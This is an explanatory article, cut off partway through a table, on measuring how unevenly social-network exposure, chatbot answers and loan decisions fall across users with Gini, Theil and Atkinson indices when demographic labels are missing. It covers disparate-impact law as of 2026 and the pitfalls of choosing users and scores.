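# Measuring how unevenly an AI system's outputs fall across users with Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices when demographic labels are missing

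## Disparate impact, missing labels and the appeal of economic indices

The Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices are statistics from economics. Each one turns a list of incomes into a single number, which is zero when everybody has the same income and rises as a few people hold more of the total. Since about 2020 some researchers and companies have applied them to other lists, such as the number of views each account on a social network receives, or the number of correct answers each user gets from a language model. The indices appeal to them because they require only one number per person, while the usual tests for unfair treatment also require each person's race, sex or age, which the company that runs the system often hasn't recorded.

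A social network can measure how often its feed-ranking software shows each author's posts to other people, even if it doesn't know the authors' race or gender. *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2021) describes how Twitter logged an impression whenever at least half of a tweet was visible on a reader's screen for at least 500 milliseconds. An author's exposure is the total number of impressions their posts receive. A network's operator might see that an account received 212 impressions in August, but not whether it belongs to a woman or a Black person, because the sign-up form never asked. If a change to the ranking software cut the reach of Black women by a third, the operator would have the impression counts for every affected account but couldn't group them by race and gender to find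 the disparity.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Lawyers call this kind of harm disparate impact. It occurs when a rule or system that is neutral on its face produces a markedly worse result for one protected group than for another, whether or not anyone intended it. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a US employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected class, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* summarises. A textbook case is a minimum height for prison guards, which doesn't mention sex but excludes far more women than men. The gap alone does not decide a case, because the employer may still justify the practice as related to the job.

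Since 1978, when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, US agencies have used a rule of thumb to decide when a gap in selection rates deserves attention. They generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if any group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs and the employer hires 50 of the men and 35 of the women, the ratio of the rates is 0.70, which is below the threshold. If the employer had hired 40 women, the ratio would have been 0.80, which meets it. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact, and a larger one may not, for instance when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

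The same arithmetic applies to the social network only by analogy, since the guidelines concern hiring. If women's accounts average 65 impressions and men's average 90, the ratio is 0.72. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, use a similar measure for groups on Twitter. They divide the lowest group average by the highest and subtract the ratio from one, so zero means equal averages. The example above would score 0.28, and the four-fifths threshold corresponds to 0.2.

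All of this compares named groups. Without the column recording sex in the hiring example, we would know only that the employer hired 85 people out of 200. That total is equally consistent with 50 men and 35 women, 42 men and 43 women, or 85 men and no women.

### Why the labels are missing

A demographic label is a record that a person belongs to a group such as a race, sex or age band. Often nobody collects it because a feed or chatbot works without it. Lazovich and colleagues note that companies also avoid collecting such data for privacy or legal reasons, and that the data they do have is often noisy. Ghosh and colleagues add cost and logistics, which are major obstacles for a system with many millions of users, and point out that collecting the labels may be illegal in fields such as insurance and lending. US credit rules have long barred most lenders from asking applicants about race,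 with mortgages as the main exception. A credit-card issuer could therefore be liable for a racial gap even though it could not lawfully ask applicants for the data needed to measure it directly.

Asking users for their demographics does not fully solve the problem either, because they can decline to answer, and those who decline may differ from those who answer. The answers may therefore not represent all users. Outside records are also incomplete. Ghosh and colleagues used a dataset that links 1.6 million Twitter accounts to public US voter records from a data vendor. It lists some people's gender as "Unknown" or race as "Uncoded", and Asian users are heavily under-represented.

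The remaining option is to guess the labels, usually with a classifier that infers race or sex from a name, a photograph or behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues warn that careless use of guessed labels can make matters worse, and that inferring sensitive traits of people who never agreed to it is an ethical problem in itself. Labelling errors can also hide a gap. If equal numbers of women and men average 65 and 90 impressions, the ratio is 0.72, which fails the four-fifths threshold. If a classifier then mislabels one person in five at random, the averages become 70 for accounts marked as women's and 85 for those marked as men's, and the ratio rises to 0.82, which passes. When the errors are not random, for instance because the classifier does worse on less active accounts, the measured gap can be too large or too small.

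### The law in late 2026

European data-protection law lets organisations process "special categories" of personal data, such as racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, only under an exception. Sex and age are not special categories, so an operator may record them under the ordinary rules. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception for detecting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning firms that build AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring. The operator of an ordinary social feed could not rely on it.

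It can now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, deleted Article 10(5) and inserted a broader Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems keep their permission. Providers of all other AI systems and models gain one, and so do deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work. The conditions are strict:

- The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, and for the newly covered organisations the bias must be of a kind likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination.
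- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job.
- The organisation must pseudonymise the data, control who sees it and pass it to nobody else.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period runs out, and keep a written record of why it needed the data.

The article expressly creates no duty for the newly covered organisations to test for anything. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers. Permission to process labels also doesn't supply them, so a network that never asked its users about their ethnic origin still has no such labels to process.

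The condition about other data makes the statistical power of inequality indices legally relevant. If an index computed from unlabelled logs could detect bias between ethnic groups, a company would find it hard to argue that it strictly needed ethnic labels as well. An index that cannot detect such bias is no reason to withhold the labels. This is one reading of the wording, and a court might read it differently.

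In the United States, the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* lists two rule changes that followed. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact provisions in its rules for recipients of federal money, and in January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to remove its own disparate-impact rules. HUD later extended the proposal to the bodies it funds.

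Federal consumer credit rules have expressly excluded the "effects test", the field's name for disparate impact, since 21 July 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. A lawsuit is challenging the change, but the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, briefing will end in January 2027 at the earliest.

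In employment, the Justice Department announced its opinion on 9 June 2026 that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. In its view, an employer need only show that a hiring test is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. A claimant must show that the particular practice directly caused the unequal outcome, and must name an alternative that works equally well for the employer with a smaller gap. The EEOC may soon drop the four-fifths rule too, since it plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the official timetable schedules final action for November 2026, with the change taking effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House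 for review. The agency appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

Much of the underlying law remains in force. Congress has not amended Title VII, and Epstein Becker Green points out that the June opinion binds only the EEOC. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law survive the opinion. Anyone who brings such a claim has to compare groups, so a Gini index over all applicants would not help them.

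Some official labels may also disappear. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC (2026) voted to propose ending the annual reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workforce in aggregate. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that companies with at least 100 employees have filed them since 1966. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for uncovering patterns of discrimination. Because the reports cover employees and not the users of a social network, losing them would matter more for AI systems that screen or promote workers.

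### Measuring everyone instead

An operator without demographic labels can still measure how unevenly results fall across all its users. It can give each user one number, the user-level outcome, and calculate an inequality index from these numbers as an economist would from a list of incomes. The operator can then compare the index before and after a change to the software. Researchers at LinkedIn did this with the Atkinson index in 2020, and Lazovich and colleagues tried a wider set of measures at Twitter.

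Missing labels are not the only reason to use inequality indices. Most fairness measures test a single classifier, and Lazovich and colleagues object that what reaches a user is normally the product of many connected systems. On Twitter, according to Ghosh and colleagues, up to dozens of models and hand-written rules helped decide whether a tweet appeared in a user's timeline, and making each model fair separately need not make the timeline fair. A count of the resulting impressions reflects the combined effect of all of them. Group comparisons also depend on choosing the right groups, and a list that includes women and Black users only as separate groups can miss a harm that falls only on Black women. Finally, one may object to a platform on which a tiny minority gets nearly all the attention, whoever is in that minority, and this objection would stand even if the indices turned out to be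 useless for finding discrimination.

A Gini, Theil or Atkinson index over all users is not a substitute for a group comparison, because it measures vertical inequality, while disparate impact is a matter of horizontal inequality. Economists use "vertical inequality" for inequality among individuals ranked from bottom to top, and "horizontal inequality" for inequality between groups, such as ethnic groups or the sexes. The development economist Frances Stewart brought the second term into wide use in the early 2000s. It is separate from "horizontal equity" in tax theory, the principle that people in like circumstances should pay like tax.

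A small example shows how much these can differ. The table gives three ways of dividing 100 impressions among four accounts, two belonging to women and two to men.

| Division | Women's accounts | Men's accounts | Gini index | Women's average ÷ men's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 20 | 30 and 40 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| B | 10 and 40 | 20 and 30 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| C | 15 and 15 | 35 and 35 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

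Going from A to B removes the gap between women and men but leaves the Gini index at 0.25. Going from A to C lowers the index but leaves women as far behind as before. An operator without labels would see only the Gini column, where the move to C looks like progress. Ghosh and colleagues make the same point with an example of six people. They accept that lower overall inequality does not guarantee smaller gaps between groups, and treat whether the two tend to fall together on a real platform as an empirical question.

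Anyone who wants to read a falling index as good news needs to know whether it reveals anything about groups that nobody has labelled, and whether the logged number has much to do with welfare, meaning how well off the system leaves the user. The table rules out a guarantee about unlabelled groups, but an index might still limit how large a hidden gap could be, or usually move in the same direction as the gap. As for welfare, people can at least spend income, whereas an impression is half a tweet on a screen for half a second. Lazovich and colleagues call engagement, meaning likes, replies and other actions by readers, "most definitely not the only measure of value" that people get from Twitter. An operator could make impressions more equal by filling feeds with posts that nobody wants to read.

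## How the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices are calculated

Suppose a small social network has ten users, and the operator counts the impressions each user's posts receive in a month. The counts, in thousands, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 10 and 20. The total is 50 and the mean is 5. Only two users are above the mean, and the largest account has as many impressions as the eight smallest combined.

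### The Lorenz curve

In 1905 the American economist Max Lorenz published a way to graph such a distribution. Users are ranked from fewest impressions to most. The horizontal axis shows the cumulative share of users, and the vertical axis shows their cumulative share of impressions. In the example, the lowest 20% of users have 4% of the impressions, the lowest 50% have 18%, the lowest 80% have 40% and the lowest 90% have 60%. The curve therefore stays low for most of its length and rises steeply at the right-hand end. If all ten users had 5,000 impressions each, it would be a straight diagonal line. The further the curve falls below that diagonal, the more unequal the distribution.

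### The Gini index

The Gini index measures the average gap between two users. Pick a user at random, put them back, pick again, and write down the difference between the two counts. There are 100 possible pairs of picks and their gaps add up to 500, so the average gap is 5. Dividing by twice the mean, which is 10, gives a Gini index of 0.50. With n users, outcomes x and mean μ, the formula is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²μ)

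The Lorenz curve gives the same number. The triangle under the diagonal has an area of 0.5 and the area under the example's curve is 0.25, so the space between them is half the triangle. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, sets out both definitions and their equivalence. In practice nobody compares every pair, because a network with 100 million users has ten quadrillion pairs. Sorting the users by outcome and weighting each outcome by its rank is enough. For ten users the weights are −9, −7, −5 and so on up to 9. The weighted sum in the example is 250, and dividing it by n²μ, which is 500, gives 0.50 again.

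Most accounts date the Gini index to 1912, when the Italian statistician Corrado Gini published a book on variability. *The origins of the Gini index* (Ceriani and Verme, 2012) counts 13 formulations of the index in that book. According to *The Gini coefficient* (Pellegrino, 2024), however, the book contained the average gap, Gini turned it into a ratio of concentration in 1914, and Gaetano Pietra derived today's formula from the Lorenz curve in 1915. When one user has everything, Gini's ratio equals 1, while the modern index reaches its maximum of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten users and indistinguishable from 1 for a few million.

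### The Theil index and its family

The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil borrowed an index from information theory in 1967. It compares each user's share of the population with their share of the outcome. Every user in the example is 10% of the population. The biggest account has 40% of the impressions, four times its population share, and contributes 0.40 × ln 4, or 0.55. The account with 10,000 impressions has 20% and contributes 0.20 × ln 2, or 0.14. Users below the mean contribute small negative amounts, for instance 0.02 × ln 0.2, or −0.03, for each of the two at the bottom. The ten contributions add up to 0.46. In symbols, with sᵢ for user i's share of the total:

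T = Σᵢ sᵢ ln(n sᵢ)

The Theil index is zero when the two sets of shares match. Its maximum is ln n, which is 2.30 for ten users and grows with the population, so a value of 0.46 can't be read as 46% of the maximum. Amartya Sen criticized the formula as arbitrary and not very intuitive. Economists use it anyway, mainly because it splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them, which the Gini index generally doesn't.

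Theil's index belongs to a family, the generalized entropy indices, whose members differ in a parameter α:

GE(α) = ((1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ)^α − 1) ÷ (α² − α)

Setting α to 2 gives half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The variance of the ten counts is 31 and the squared mean is 25, so GE(2) is half of 31/25, or 0.62. Because this index squares the outcomes, it depends heavily on the largest ones. If each count is divided by the mean and then squared, the squares add up to 22.4, and the biggest account contributes 16 of that. Theil's index is the limit as α approaches 1. The limit as α approaches 0 is the mean log deviation, a second index of Theil's, which is 0.44 here.

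### The Atkinson index

The Gini and Theil indices describe how spread out a list of numbers is. In 1970 the British economist Tony Atkinson asked instead how much welfare is lost when a distribution is unequal, as judged by someone who dislikes inequality. Hugh Dalton had proposed measuring inequality by lost welfare in 1920, and Serge-Christophe Kolm had published ideas close to Atkinson's in 1969, as Aaberge and colleagues (2017) note, but Atkinson's paper was the one that changed how economists worked.

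Atkinson imagined an impartial judge who rates whole distributions. For any unequal distribution there is some equal amount per person that the judge would rate just as highly, known as the equally-distributed-equivalent. The Atkinson index is the shortfall of that amount from the mean, as a share of the mean:

A(ε) = 1 − ((1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ)^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

The inequality aversion parameter, ε, describes how strongly the judge dislikes inequality. At ε = 0.5, the index uses the average of the square roots of the ten counts, which is 1.99. Squaring that average gives 3.97, so the index is 1 − 3.97/5, or 0.21. At ε = 1, the formula above is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten counts. The geometric mean is 3.21, so the index is 0.36. A judge with ε = 1 would accept losing 36% of all impressions if the rest were shared equally. At ε = 2, the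 figure is 54%.

This reading makes the Atkinson index easier to explain than the Gini or Theil index, but it uses "social welfare" in a narrow sense. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, points out that the term means the judge's rating of the distribution, not a sum of people's well-being. If the input is impressions, the judge is rating only how impressions are distributed.

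### How ε encodes a value judgement

A two-user example shows what an operator commits to by choosing ε. One user has 1,000 impressions and the other has 4,000, so the mean is 2,500.

| ε | Equal amount each that the judge rates as highly | Atkinson index | Largest acceptable loss in a small transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2,250 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 75% |
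| 2 | 1,600 | 0.36 | 94% |

The last column comes from a thought experiment by the American economist Arthur Okun, who in 1975 imagined carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket and asked how big a leak people would tolerate. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) connects the leak to Atkinson's parameter. A judge is indifferent to a small transfer when the ratio of the two outcomes, raised to the power ε, equals 1/(1 − b), where b is the share lost. On a social network, impressions might be lost because readers close the app sooner when the feed features less popular authors. Suppose a new ranking rule takes 100 impressions from the larger account and gives the smaller one 30. A judge with ε = 1 would approve, because they need at least 25 to arrive, while a judge with ε = 0.5 would need 50 and refuse.

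Okun imagined taxing a family with $45,000 to help four families with $5,000 each, and was willing to lose up to 60% of the money. Gaspar and colleagues calculate that this corresponds to an ε of about 0.43. In a Finnish survey of 3,000 adults that they describe, fewer than 30% supported a transfer from the top tenth of earners to the bottom tenth when half the money would be lost, which suggests that the typical ε is below 0.5. But when the same people chose among several hypothetical income distributions, most picked the most equal one, which implies a typical ε of 3 or more. Estimates from actual tax and benefit systems fall between these, with values below 1 for the United States and between 1 and 3 for Belgium and Scandinavia. All of this evidence concerns income, and it is a stretch to apply any of these numbers to impressions or chatbot answers, because people who receive the fewest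 of those don't go hungry as a result.

A company that reports only a Gini index is still making an implicit value judgement, because, as Creedy notes, the index weights people by rank. For the ten users, the weights fall in steps of two from 19 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and few people who quote a Gini index would recognise these weights as their own values. Adding up the weighted counts and dividing by 100 gives 2.5, which is the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini index.

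The choice of statistic can also affect how people judge a distribution. Siniakova, Sund and van der Weele (2026), in *The Metric is the Message*, showed 1,246 Americans the income distributions of several countries. On scales from 0 to 10, participants who saw a Gini index beside the chart rated the same distributions about 0.3 points fairer and 0.4 points more equal than participants who saw only the chart. Those who saw the share of income going to the top 10% chose tax rates 3.5 percentage points higher than those who saw the Gini index. These effects are modest and come from income charts, but they may be relevant to a company presenting a fairness statistic to regulators.

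### What the indices have in common

The Gini, Theil and GE(2) indices, and the Atkinson index with ε above zero, all satisfy four axioms, and each axiom has consequences for a platform that uses these indices.

Anonymity means that swapping two users' outcomes leaves the index unchanged. An operator therefore needs no demographic labels to calculate it, but cannot learn from it which users have the lowest outcomes. The index also does not measure turnover. If the accounts with 20,000 and 1,000 impressions swap places every month, the Gini index is 0.50 each month, the same as if they never swapped.

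An index satisfies replication if copying the whole population leaves it unchanged, so an operator can compare a country with 2 million users to one with 40 million. Gini's 1914 ratio fails this test because it is 0.56 for the ten users and 0.53 for two identical sets of them. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, report that some critics object to the axiom. If one person in a group of five has everything, inequality is as high as it can be. If two such groups merge, two people in ten share everything and inequality could still rise, so these critics conclude that the merged group is less unequal. Schwartz and Winship reply that one person owning everything among a thousand is much more unequal than one among five, and for large populations the dispute makes almost no numerical difference.

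Scale invariance means that multiplying everyone's outcome by the same number leaves the index unchanged. This lets an operator compare a busy December with a quiet August, or count outcomes in thousands. However, the index also stays the same when a system gets worse by the same proportion for every user. If a fault halves every user's reach, the Gini index remains 0.50 and the other indices also keep their values. The same would happen if a chatbot went from mediocre to useless in equal proportion for everyone.

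Under the transfer principle, inequality falls when some of the outcome moves from a better-off user to a worse-off one without reversing their order. This axiom is what makes these indices measures of inequality, though Creedy observes that not everyone will accept every case. Moving 4,000 impressions from the biggest account to the second biggest lowers the Gini index from 0.50 to 0.48, but the other eight users gain nothing and now face two large accounts instead of a single much larger one.

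### When the index falls and nobody gains

An index of this type can also fall because the best-off lose, which philosophers call levelling down. The table shows the original counts for the ten users, followed by three changes to them. In the second row, every count halves. In the third, the biggest account drops from 20,000 to 10,000 and the others stay the same. In the fourth, the two smallest accounts fall from 1,000 to 500, the biggest falls from 20,000 to 15,000, and the two accounts with 4,000 rise to 7,000.

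| Distribution | Mean (thousands) | Gini | Theil | Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | Atkinson, ε = 1 | GE(2) | Mean × (1 − Atkinson), ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 3.21 |
| All halved | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.60 |
| Top account cut to 10 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 2.99 |
| Mixed case | 5.0 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 3.03 |

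Cutting the top account lowers every index in the table and halves GE(2), although it leaves one user worse off and no user better off. Someone who objects to concentrated attention as such might still welcome this. But the operator can't tell from the index alone, and should know, whether inequality fell because other users gained or only because the top user lost.

The last column partly remedies this. Creedy multiplies the mean by one minus the Atkinson index, which recovers the equally-distributed-equivalent. This value falls from 3.21 to 1.60 when everyone's reach halves and to 2.99 when only the top account loses. It falls whenever somebody loses and nobody gains. Readers cannot make this check if an operator publishes an inequality index without the mean.

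### When the indices disagree

In the mixed case the Gini, Theil and GE(2) indices all fall, while the Atkinson index at ε = 1 rises. They can disagree because the new Lorenz curve starts below the old one and then crosses it. The lowest 60% of users now have 22% of the impressions, down from 24%, while the lowest 80% have 50%, up from 40%.

If one Lorenz curve lies above another along its whole length, every index that satisfies the four axioms ranks the two distributions the same way, and the choice of index affects only the size of the difference. If the curves cross, the indices can disagree. *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* explains that some inequality-averse judge will then prefer the first distribution and another will prefer the second. Under the Atkinson index, the mixed case counts as an improvement when ε is below about 0.65. At higher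 values of ε it counts as a step back, because two users lost half their small audience.

Lorenz curves often cross, at least for incomes. Schwartz and Winship compared twelve countries around 1950 and found that the curves crossed in 50 of the 66 pairs. The Gini index and the coefficient of variation, which always ranks distributions in the same order as GE(2), ranked ten pairs in opposite orders. So two particular indices often give the same ranking even when the curves cross, but an operator can't count on it.

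The disagreements arise because the indices differ in where they are most sensitive. For example, one impression could move from an account with 2,000 to one with 1,000, or from an account with 20,000 to one with 10,000. The Gini index falls equally in both cases if each pair of accounts is the same number of places apart in the ranking, because its change depends only on that gap. The Theil index also falls equally, because the ratio is two to one in both cases. GE(2) falls ten times as much for the transfer between the larger accounts. The Atkinson index falls more for the transfer between the smaller accounts, ten times as much at ε = 1 and a hundred times as much at ε = 2.

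An operator worried about users whom the system barely serves should therefore not rely on the Gini index, which weights a small author's first readers much like a celebrity's next few. An Atkinson index with a high ε suits this purpose better, but it is also more fragile, because a few tiny counts can dominate the result and a single zero raises it to its maximum once ε reaches 1.

### Relative or absolute inequality

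Scale invariance is the most contestable of the four axioms. It makes inequality depend on ratios. Dalton doubted this in 1920, believing that raising everyone's income by the same proportion makes a society more unequal, while raising it by the same amount makes it less so. Kolm took up the question in 1976, calling relative measures, which ignore proportional changes, "rightist" and absolute measures, which ignore equal additions, "leftist".

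The case for the absolute view is clearest when the total grows. *Dividing a cake (or) Distributional values in the measurement of economic inequality* (Subramanian, 2014) gives an example in which two people start with 1 and 100 units and end with 2 and 105. The poorer person's holding doubles while the richer person's grows by 5%, so inequality falls sharply on any relative index. Yet the richer person received five of the six new units, and the gap between them widened from 99 to 103. Relative and absolute measures can also disagree on real data. Studies that Subramanian reviews found that inequality between countries fell from 1980 to 2009 on several relative measures but rose on absolute ones.

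The absolute version of the Gini index is half the average gap between users, without the division by the mean. For the ten users, it is 2,500 impressions. If everyone's reach doubles, the ordinary Gini index stays at 0.50 and the absolute one rises to 5,000. Kolm also devised an absolute counterpart to the Atkinson index, which measures the judge's loss in impressions per user instead of as a percentage.

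Absolute measures also have problems. Subramanian compares two people who have 1 million and 2 million with two who have nothing and 1 million. The gap is the same, so an absolute measure gives both pairs the same score, even though one person in the second pair has nothing. Absolute measures can also be worse than relative ones for an operator worried about decline. When a fault halves everyone's reach, the absolute Gini index falls from 2,500 to 1,250, so the system appears fairer although it has become worse for every user. Kolm suggested "centrist" measures, which rise with proportional growth and fall with equal additions. One of them multiplies the standard deviation by the coefficient of variation, but it also halves when every outcome halves.

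The right view seems to depend on what the system distributes. Authors on a social network compete for a limited supply of attention, so it is reasonable to care about their shares. Chatbot users don't compete for correct answers in this way, since one user's good answer takes nothing from another. Suppose two users get 20 and 40 correct answers out of 100, and an upgrade raises these to 40 and 80. The Gini index of correct answers is 0.17 before and after. If the operator counts wrong answers instead, they fall from 80 and 60 to 60 and 20, and the Gini index more than triples, from 0.07 to 0.25. The absolute gap doubles from 20 to 40 either way.

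## What the indices need as input

Before applying any formula, an operator has to decide whose outcomes to include and what number should represent each person's outcome. These choices can change an index more than a real change to the system would, and some can reverse the ranking of two systems.

### Who counts as a user

An impression on a social network involves two people, the writer of a post and the reader who sees it. Suppose ten readers each see ten posts in a day, and one of the network's ten writers wrote all of them. The Gini index is 0 if the operator counts impressions by reader, since everyone has ten, and 0.9 if it counts by writer, since one person has all 100. Lazovich and colleagues counted by writer, because people who share content depend on how the software ranks it. On a jobs site, the two sides are members and vacancies. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques,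 Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes how LinkedIn measured inequality in its members' activity and, for one feature, in the number of applications each job posting received.

Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests songs, films or products, often calculate the Gini index over items instead of people. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) describes item fairness as usually concerning how exposure differs across items or types of items. If a musician has one popular song and nine that nobody hears, an index over songs includes ten very unequal numbers for that musician, while an index over musicians includes only one. An operator who wants to measure inequality among musicians first has to add up the exposure of each musician's songs.

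An index's value also depends on whether the list includes items that the software never recommends. The Gini index in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) covers every item in the dataset, while *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023) also discusses an entropy measure that covers only the recommended items. If the software recommends five of a catalogue's ten songs equally often and never recommends the other five, the Gini index is 0 over the recommended songs and 0.5 over the whole catalogue.

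Inactive users have the same effect. The ten users in the earlier example have between 1,000 and 20,000 impressions each and a Gini index of 0.50. Adding ten registered users who received no impressions raises the index to 0.75, although nobody's reach has changed. In general, if a share z of users receive no impressions and the Gini index among the rest is G, the index over everyone is z + (1 − z)G. A network where 90% of accounts are inactive therefore scores at least 0.9, however equal the other accounts are.

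People who never post can't receive impressions, so an index that includes them mostly reflects how many people prefer to read. But an index over only active users can improve because the system drives people away. If the four of the ten users with the fewest impressions leave, the Gini index falls from 0.50 to 0.40 for the remaining six, which looks like progress. If the operator keeps those four on the list with zero impressions, the index rises to 0.64. An operator comparing two months should therefore fix the list at the start and keep the people who leave.

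Lazovich and colleagues included authors who posted in August 2021, had at least one follower and had at least one tweet selected for display on somebody's timeline, even if those authors received no interactions. This gave them more than 100 million authors. The display condition is debatable because it excludes anyone whose tweets the software never selected, and those authors may be the worst served of all.

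Companies usually test a new feature on only some of their users, which raises a similar problem. Saint-Jacques and colleagues imagine a feature that is offered only to members with medium or high activity and makes the medium group more active. Suppose that of ten members, seven visit once a week, two visit five times and one visits ten times, and the feature raises the two medium members to eight visits. Among the three members in the test, the Gini index falls from 0.17 to 0.05. Among all ten, it rises from 0.48 to 0.50 because the seven have fallen further behind. The index for all members would have fallen too if the low, medium and high groups had been the same size. Because the two results can differ, LinkedIn also estimates the effect on the whole site.

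Finally, logs record accounts, not people. If the owner of the 20,000-impression account splits it into two accounts with 10,000 each, the Gini index falls from 0.50 to 0.40 even though the owner's audience hasn't changed. Idle fake accounts raise the index. The opposite problem is also likely with chatbots, because a family or an office may share one login.

### What kind of number

Each person's score must not be negative. Suppose an operator scores two authors by likes minus complaints and gets −4 and 6. The Gini formula then gives 2.5, which is meaningless on a scale that should end at 1, and the Atkinson formula at ε = 0.5 requires the square root of a negative number.

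The number must also have a true zero, where zero means none of the thing being measured. *When the technical is also normative* (Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of scale. On an ordinal scale, such as "poor, fair, good", only the order has meaning. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences have meaning but ratios do not, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a true zero, so both differences and ratios have meaning. The Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices need a ratio scale because they all compare people's outcomes with the mean by division.

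Health researchers often break this rule when they use the concentration index, a relative of the Gini index that ranks people by income and measures how unequally health is spread along that ranking. Contoyannis and colleagues reviewed 44 studies that used the index or one of its variants, and only nine had a health measure on a ratio scale, although some of the variants allow other scales.

Star ratings for a chatbot are ordinal, and they usually start at one. Suppose chatbot P's two users give it one and two stars, and chatbot Q's two users give it two and five. The Gini index is 0.17 for P and 0.21 for Q, so P looks more equal. If the operator stores the same ratings as 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, which represents the users' opinions equally well, the index is 0.50 for P and 0.30 for Q, so Q looks more equal.

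The numbers must also be comparable between people. One user's four stars may express the same satisfaction as another's three, and 80% correct answers means less to someone who asks only easy questions. Higher numbers must mean better outcomes for the user. Lazovich and colleagues warn that the indices are less useful when it is unclear whether a quantity is a benefit or a harm. For example, replies to a post may be praise or abuse. Even a number that meets all these conditions may be a poor measure of welfare.

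### Turning decisions into scores

A decision to grant or refuse a loan is not a quantity, so somebody has to turn it into one. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, proposed a "benefit function" for this purpose:

b = ŷ − y + 1

Each person's score is ŷ − y + 1, where y is the decision the person deserves and ŷ is the one the software makes, with 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable. An applicant who would repay but is refused a loan scores 0. Anyone who receives the correct decision scores 1, including an applicant who would default and is refused. An applicant who gets a loan and will default scores 2. Without the +1, the scores would be −1, 0 and 1, and the indices would not work.

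Speicher and colleagues compare two classifiers that each judge the same ten people. The first wrongly refuses two people and wrongly accepts two, while the second makes three errors of each kind. The mean score is 1 for both, and the variances are 0.4 and 0.6. GE(2) is half the variance divided by the squared mean, so it is 0.2 for the first classifier and 0.3 for the second.

Adding 1 to every score makes the possible scores 1, 2 and 3. The variances stay the same but the mean doubles, so unfairness as measured by GE(2) falls by three quarters, to 0.05 and 0.075, although no decision has changed.

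The ranking stays the same in that example because both classifiers have the same mean, but it may change when the means differ. Suppose lender A wrongly refuses two of its ten applicants, lender B wrongly approves four of its ten, and all other decisions are correct.

| Scores for wrong refusal, correct decision, wrong approval | GE(2), lender A | GE(2), lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.125 | 0.061 |
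| 1, 2, 3 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 |

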